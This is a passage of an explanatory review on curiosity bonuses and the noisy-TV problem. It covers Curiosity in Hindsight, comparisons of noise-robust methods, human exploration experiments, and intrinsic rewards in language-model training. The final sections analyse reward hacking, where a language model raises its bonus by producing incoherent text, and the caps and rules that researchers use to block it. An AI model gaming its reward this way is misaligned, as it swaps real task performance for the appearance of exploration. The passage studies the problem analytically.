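An agent can infer from an outcome what the noise must have been, instead of estimating how large the noise is. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but a player who knows the rules can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, which made the loss certain. A player who doesn't know the rules can't infer this and can still learn from more bets. The agent should therefore earn reward only for outcomes it can't explain even in hindsight.

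Their method adds a variable z, which should hold everything about the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. It uses three networks:

- The generator receives the current observation x, the action a and the next observation x′, and produces z.
- The reconstructor predicts x′ from x, a and z.
- The critic measures how much z reveals about x and a.

The reward is

r_intrinsic = (1/κ) · ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log [p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

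where κ sets the balance between the terms. The first term is the error that remains with the help of z. The second is positive on average if z depends on the agent's situation or action, and zero if it doesn't.

Both terms are necessary. Without the second, the generator could copy the whole of x′ into z, the reconstructor would make no errors, and the agent would have no reason to explore. The second term prevents this because most of what the agent observes depends on where it was. For example, the walls of the next room follow from the agent's position and action, so a z that described the walls would reveal both. The reconstructor has to learn to predict the walls instead, and its errors reward the agent until it does.

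Suppose a television shows one of 30 pictures at random when the agent presses a button. Identifying the picture takes about 4.9 bits, which z can hold. The reconstructor still has to learn what the 30 pictures look like, so the agent gets reward from the television only until it has learned them. With sticky actions, z needs to hold only whether the game repeated the previous action. With that information, a good model can predict which room appears after the boundary in Montezuma's Revenge, so the agent stops getting reward for moving back and forth.

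Jarrett and colleagues proved that for a small enough κ, the average reward is never lower than the KL divergence between the world and the model, which is the part that learning can remove. They also proved that the reward reaches zero if the networks can represent the world exactly and training finds their best parameters, whereas a surprisal bonus falls only as far as the entropy.

In practice the critic learns to use x and a to pick out a transition's true z from a set that also contains 31 z's from other transitions in the same batch. If it succeeds, z has leaked information about x and a. In the proof, this measurement becomes exact only with an unlimited number of comparisons. When they trained the policy, Jarrett and colleagues dropped the leakage term, which stayed close to zero, and rewarded the agent only for the reconstruction error.

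They tested the idea on BYOL-Explore, a curiosity agent from 2022 that predicts its own learned features of future screens. The first world was a small maze with four blocks, and the agents had no extrinsic reward. Without noise, BYOL-Explore, its hindsight version and RND all got past the four blocks. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the second, while the other two still explored the whole maze. When standing still produced a layer of random pixels, BYOL-Explore stood still indefinitely. RND also did much worse, but the hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise.

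The tests with sticky actions used a 10% chance of repeating the previous action. In Montezuma's Revenge, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress with its bonus alone and little more when it also received the game score. The hindsight agent found most of the rooms in both cases. Without sticky actions the two agents did equally well, so the additional networks did not hurt performance where there was no noise to remove. With the bonus alone, the hindsight agent also did better than BYOL-Explore in most of the ten hardest exploration games on Atari, although Jarrett and colleagues ran each of these tests only once.

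Noise still affects the game after it is removed from the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the hindsight agent found about 25% fewer rooms with sticky actions than without, and its average score was about 75% lower. Jarrett and colleagues explain that a repeated action can kill the player at a dangerous spot, so the agent spends more of its time in the early rooms.

The 10% repeat rate is also a milder test than the 25% that Burda and colleagues used. The noise term at a room boundary is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the squared difference between the screens, about half as large as with 25%. BYOL-Explore still failed, which suggests that the weaker noise was enough to trap the agent.

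One weakness of the method is its sensitivity to the size of z, which was 256 numbers in every experiment. If z is too small to hold all the randomness, some noise stays in the reward. If it is very large, keeping it independent of x and a becomes harder, and learning may slow down. The designer rarely knows how much randomness there is. Another weakness is leakage, where z contains information that the agent could have predicted. Measurements in Montezuma's Revenge found some leakage, though z contained less of this information than x and a did. Without sticky actions and without the game score, the agent's exploration depended noticeably on the strength of the critic's penalty for leakage.

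The third weak point is the assumption that the networks can represent the world. Jarrett and colleagues argue that z can also absorb some of what a limited model fails to learn, which keeps these failures from becoming traps. In their experiments, the errors became small but did not reach zero. They add that the remaining error is harmless if spread evenly, because an agent gets stuck only where the error is much higher than elsewhere.

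### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What the agent must learn in addition | How it fails | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric mapping agent (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | A variance for every number in the observation | Predicts high variance for things it hasn't learned yet; depends on η and λ | A second output on the forward model |
| Learned baseline (Bhaskara and Wang) | The error that will remain | Mistakes slow learning for noise, and then does not return to correct itself | A small second network and a second measurement of each error |
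| Learning Progress Monitoring (*Beyond Noisy-TVs*) | The previous model's expected error | Pays nothing for a discovery until the model improves; pays for tiny improvements | A second network and a short queue of errors |
| Curiosity in Hindsight (Jarrett and colleagues) | The random cause of each outcome | Leaks predictable information into z, or z is too small for the noise | Two more networks, trained in alternation with the critic |

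None of the four methods needs much computation compared with the forward model. In the grid world, the learned baseline's critic had about 8,000 parameters and the forward model about 267,000. LPM and AMA need similar amounts of computation, according to the LPM paper. The hindsight method is the most complicated, because its generator and reconstructor train to reduce the measured leakage while its critic trains to expose it.

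The alternative is to train an ensemble of forward models on the agent's experience and reward the agent when their predictions disagree. The disagreement should shrink in front of static, as every model learns to predict grey. This method requires several forward models instead of one. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, it resisted the noise in the grid rooms but failed in Mario and Space Invaders, where the noise kept producing new images.

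The published results don't rank the four methods. Each did best in experiments that its own inventors designed, and only *Beyond Noisy-TVs* compared its method, LPM, with another of the four, AMA. LPM did better. Bhaskara and Wang compared their reward only with others that use a single forward model, which left out AMA and LPM. Jarrett and colleagues list AMA in a table of earlier methods but did not run it, and their experiments used features, while AMA predicted pixels in most of its tests.

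## Are people and language models caught in the same way?

People also spend time, sometimes a lot of it, on purely random things, but simply seeking prediction errors does not explain their choices well. Their goals matter, as do novelty and their sense of whether they are improving. When a language model adds a word to a text, no outside randomness is involved, so noise can trap it only if its bonus rewards its own random choices or text from another source.

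### A guessing game with no answer

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, only one feature varied, and it determined the answer. The next family had a second feature that didn't affect the answer, and in the hardest learnable family the answer depended on two features together. In the last family, the food was drawn at random every time, so no player could expect to guess right more than half the time. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players were free to choose a family on each of 250 more turns.

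The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 only had to finish. The table shows how each group divided its free turns.

| Family | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature plus an irrelevant one | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

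The people who were trying to learn spent about 92 of their 250 turns on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. Nobody had told them that a family was random, and they faced a test on all four, so it made sense to practise the one they did worst on. Some also had nothing else left to learn. Even in the free group, the players who mastered all three learnable families favoured the hardest of these and the random one.

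To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a simple model to each player. It gives every family a score:

score = w₁ · recent success + w₂ · recent progress

Recent success is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 turns with that family, and recent progress is the change in that share from the earlier to the later part of those turns. The model is more likely to pick a family with a higher score. A player with a negative w₁ favors families where they often guess wrong, which is close to a prediction-error bonus, and the random family permanently has the highest score for that player. A player with a positive w₂ favors families where they are making learning progress.

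The model with both terms fitted best for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Ten and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to learning progress. That seems right, but the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, while individual players' weights differed by about 0.64, so quite a few people were probably steering away from progress. Progress is also hard to see over 15 turns. If a player only guesses, the success rates in the first seven and the last eight turns typically differ by about 26 percentage points, so the random family often seems to get easier or harder.

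After about 80 turns, players who mainly sought difficulty chose the random family more and more often, while players whose choices depended mainly on progress did not. In the end, 64% of the progress-followers mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the difficulty-seekers. Some of this gap may come from ability, because the players were not assigned to these strategies and fast learners have more progress to follow.

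### Fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested people in an environment closer to the corridor with a television. Participants saw a picture with three disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. A chain of six pictures led to a prize. Wrong clicks led to two trap pictures, and the only way out of those was back to the start. At the fourth picture in the chain, one disk led into a region of 50 pictures. In that region, two of the disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the chain.

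Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Each participant kept reaching the same one, since the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding the 2-franc prize, 19 the 3-franc and 17 the 4-franc. From the second round on, the 4-franc group had no financial reason to look for another prize.

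People searched longer, and spent more of their time in the random region, when the known prize was worth less (both correlations were roughly −0.5). Some people in the 4-franc group still went there. The 2-franc group searched about as long in the fifth round as in the second, but the evidence for this is modest. The data, from 21 people over four rounds, were 3.7 times as likely without a trend as with one. The participants were not lost, since afterwards 30 of the 57 could draw the whole route from the traps to the last picture before the prize, and at least three quarters drew each link correctly.

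Modirshanechi and colleagues grant that it was reasonable for the 2-franc group to keep looking for a better prize, and an unexplored region is a sensible place to look. The mistake, in their view, was spending so much of the search in the random region. The 4-franc group is better evidence of a pull unrelated to money, but the group is small, and the researchers had removed three people from it (and one from the 3-franc group) for taking more than three times as many actions as their group's average. They took this as a sign of inattention, but a person thoroughly caught by the random region would also take that many actions, so the published results may understate the effect.

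The researchers then compared four learning models that differed only in their intrinsic reward: novelty, surprisal, information gain, or none. They fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model described most people best and came first in each of the three prize groups, with information gain second overall. It predicted over 40% of clicks in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. The model has 27 adjustable parameters, so it is better seen as a summary of the data than as a theory of the mind, as Modirshanechi and colleagues say.

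Their novelty reward is minus the logarithm of the share of past visits that went to the current picture. Because it depends on the share of visits and not the number, it doesn't fade the way a 1/√n bonus does. Suppose someone has spent half the time in the random region, which has 50 pictures, and half on the other eight pictures. Each random picture then has 1% of the visits and a novelty of 4.6, and each of the others has 6.25% and a novelty of 2.8. These novelties become equal only when the random region has received 50/58, or 86%, of all visits, regardless of the total number of clicks. An agent with this reward is attracted to the random region because it has many pictures, and would be equally attracted to a perfectly predictable region of 50 pictures.

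Earlier work by the same group is consistent with this. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) found that novelty explained people's choices better than surprise did in an environment with traps but no random region. A poster, *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal* (2023), reports simulations in which novelty-seeking agents stayed attracted to the random region, as the people did. The poster describes the simulations as predictions made before the data.

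### Progress or novelty?

In both experiments people kept returning to something they could not learn to predict, and how often they did so depended on what they were trying to achieve. The explanations differ because the tasks were different. The random monster family soon stopped being novel, so novelty is unlikely to have kept players there, and when Ten and colleagues added familiarity to their model, success and progress still mattered. The picture task had 50 things to look at and a prize to find, and people guided by learning progress would have moved on after a round or two. *Novelty is not surprise* adds that people with a different goal, such as drawing the most accurate map, might do better to seek uncertainty.

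The two motives may also work at different moments. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), people moved freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. They tended to stay where they were making more progress. When they moved, both the progress they expected and how new the place looked affected where they went. On this account, people would approach a source of noise because it looked new, then leave because they were making no progress.

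None of these experiments used plain static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their random region to switching channels, where each click brings different content. They also see a resemblance to endless scrolling on social media, but they did not study social media use.

### Where randomness enters a language model's training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each according to the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the text with that token added as the next state. The current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so all the randomness is in the model's choice of token.

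The noise is therefore zero, in the earlier split of squared error into noise, bias and variance, for a forward model that sees both the text and the chosen token. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the token is "Paris", only one new text is possible. The error can still stay high if the forward model is too small or sees only a summary of the text.

If the bonus is instead the surprisal of the model's own tokens, the same probabilities both produce the tokens and predict them. Expected surprisal is entropy plus KL divergence, and here the KL divergence is always zero, so the whole expected bonus is entropy. The model has nothing to learn that would make the bonus fade, and it can raise the bonus by choosing tokens more randomly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is 11.5 nats per token, which the model reaches by picking every token with equal probability, producing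 gibberish. The model is like the agent with a remote control for a noisy television, except that it also generates the noise itself.

Outside randomness enters when another source, such as a user, a web page or a software tool, supplies part of the text. A tool that returned random numbers would work just like the remote control. The three main methods described below train on single answers to a fixed question, so they don't involve outside randomness.

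### Three bonuses and their limits

The methods differ in what they pay for, and in what stops the model from earning the bonus with nonsense.

In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model's answers more varied. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to score well with a reward model, itself trained on people's preferences, and this tends to make the answers more alike. Sun and colleagues added a forward model that predicts the language model's internal representation of the text after the next token. The language model gets this prediction error as a bonus reward, but only for tokens outside the k most likely. In their experiments k was 1, so the model got a bonus only when it did not choose its most likely token, which was about 20% of the time.

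This rule gives the bonus only where the model had a real choice of token. It doesn't protect against gibberish, which consists almost entirely of unlikely tokens. The rest of the reward discourages gibberish, because the reward model gives bad answers low scores, a KL penalty lowers the reward when the model drifts from its original probabilities, and the bonus has a small weight.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. One of their two bonuses is the average surprisal of the answer's tokens under the model itself, the kind that contains only entropy. (The other is the disagreement among several estimates of the expected reward.) They warn that without a limit the model might produce surprising but poor answers, which they call reward hacking. They therefore cap the bonus:

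reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · average surprisal)

Here r is the task reward, κ sets the cap, α scales the surprisal, and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. Suppose the task reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with κ at 4 and ω at 1. The total reward is then between 1 and 1.25 for a right answer and between −1 and −0.75 for a wrong one. A wrong answer can't earn more than a right one by adding gibberish, and past the cap, more gibberish doesn't raise the reward.

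A nonsensical answer can still score higher than a sensible wrong one. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, and three sensible ones get a bonus of 0.05 while a nonsensical one gets the full 0.25. After the division, the nonsensical answer scores +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so training makes the nonsense more likely. Cutting the bonus weight ω to a tenth would leave these scores unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks as well. When every answer is wrong, the advantage disappears only if the weight is zero or the cap is low enough that all the answers reach it.

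Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Navigate the Unknown* by adding their bonus after this division. Their method, IMAGINE, applies random network distillation to whole answers, so an answer unlike earlier ones gets a larger bonus. They found that giving a bonus for every token severely hurt performance. One reason is that every answer contains short beginnings but only some contain long ones, so the predictor is trained on too few long texts and the bonus favours length.

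IMAGINE gives the bonus only to wrong answers, to direct exploration towards hard questions and to make the total shrink as the model gets better. But gibberish is nearly always wrong, so this rule doesn't exclude it. The size of the bonus limits how much gibberish can gain, since it is at most 0.5 at the start and declines during training. In a group of five with one right answer, the right one scores 2 and each wrong one −0.5 before the bonus, so the maximum bonus only raises nonsense to zero. If all five are wrong and get the same task reward, they all score zero before the bonus, and nonsense can gain up to 0.5.

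The task reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments helps discourage nonsense, because a wrong answer still earns 0.1 if it is in the right format. If four wrong answers keep to the format and a nonsensical fifth doesn't, the division turns this small difference into +0.5 for each of the four and −2 for the fifth, a penalty the bonus can't offset. Nonsense inside a correctly formatted answer would avoid this penalty.

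Other designs use similar limits. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards steps to which the model gave a low probability, with a penalty that keeps a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating. *CURIO* (2026) uses a forward model and, like Sun and colleagues, gives a bonus only for tokens outside the few most likely ones. It compares each error with the average, so an unlikely token can also lower the model's reward. It gives no bonus for tokens inserted into the text rather than sampled by the model, so a random reply from a tool would earn nothing directly.

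### Does gibberish pay in practice?

Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that bonuses for single tokens reward unusual wording as if it were useful exploration, and that a model can raise its novelty score by "generating incoherent outputs". They name the methods of Sun and Dai as examples. They base this warning on how the bonuses work and don't measure how often the problem occurs.

The experiments in the three papers do show what happened when the researchers loosened one of the limits.

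| Method | Limit | Measure | No bonus | Bonus with limit | Bonus without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Pay for 20% of tokens, not all | Reward model's score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Dai and colleagues | Reduce the weight during training | Average accuracy in mathematics | 48.2% | 50.6% | 48.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Pay for wrong answers only | Accuracy on number puzzles | 67.1% | 70.7% | 69.4% |

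In Sun and colleagues' test, giving a bonus for every token made the answers worse without making them more varied. This fits the warning, but a lower score from the reward model can mean many things besides incoherence. Dai and colleagues found that a bonus with constant weight was useless by the end, and that the best schedule kept the weight high at first and then abruptly removed the bonus. One would expect this if a small weight still rewards surprising failures. These runs changed only the weight, so they don't test the cap. In Gao and colleagues' test, the gap between the last two columns is smaller than the spread between runs (about 2 percentage points). They also found that too large a bonus lowered accuracy, although a moderately oversized one still did better than no bonus.

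None of these figures measures how often the models write gibberish. The best evidence that the limits prevent it comes from Sun and colleagues, who had GPT-4 grade their models on MT-Bench, a set of general questions not used in training. All four models trained with the bonus scored 0.1 to 0.5 points higher on a 10-point scale than their counterparts trained without it, which would be unlikely if they had learned to write nonsense.
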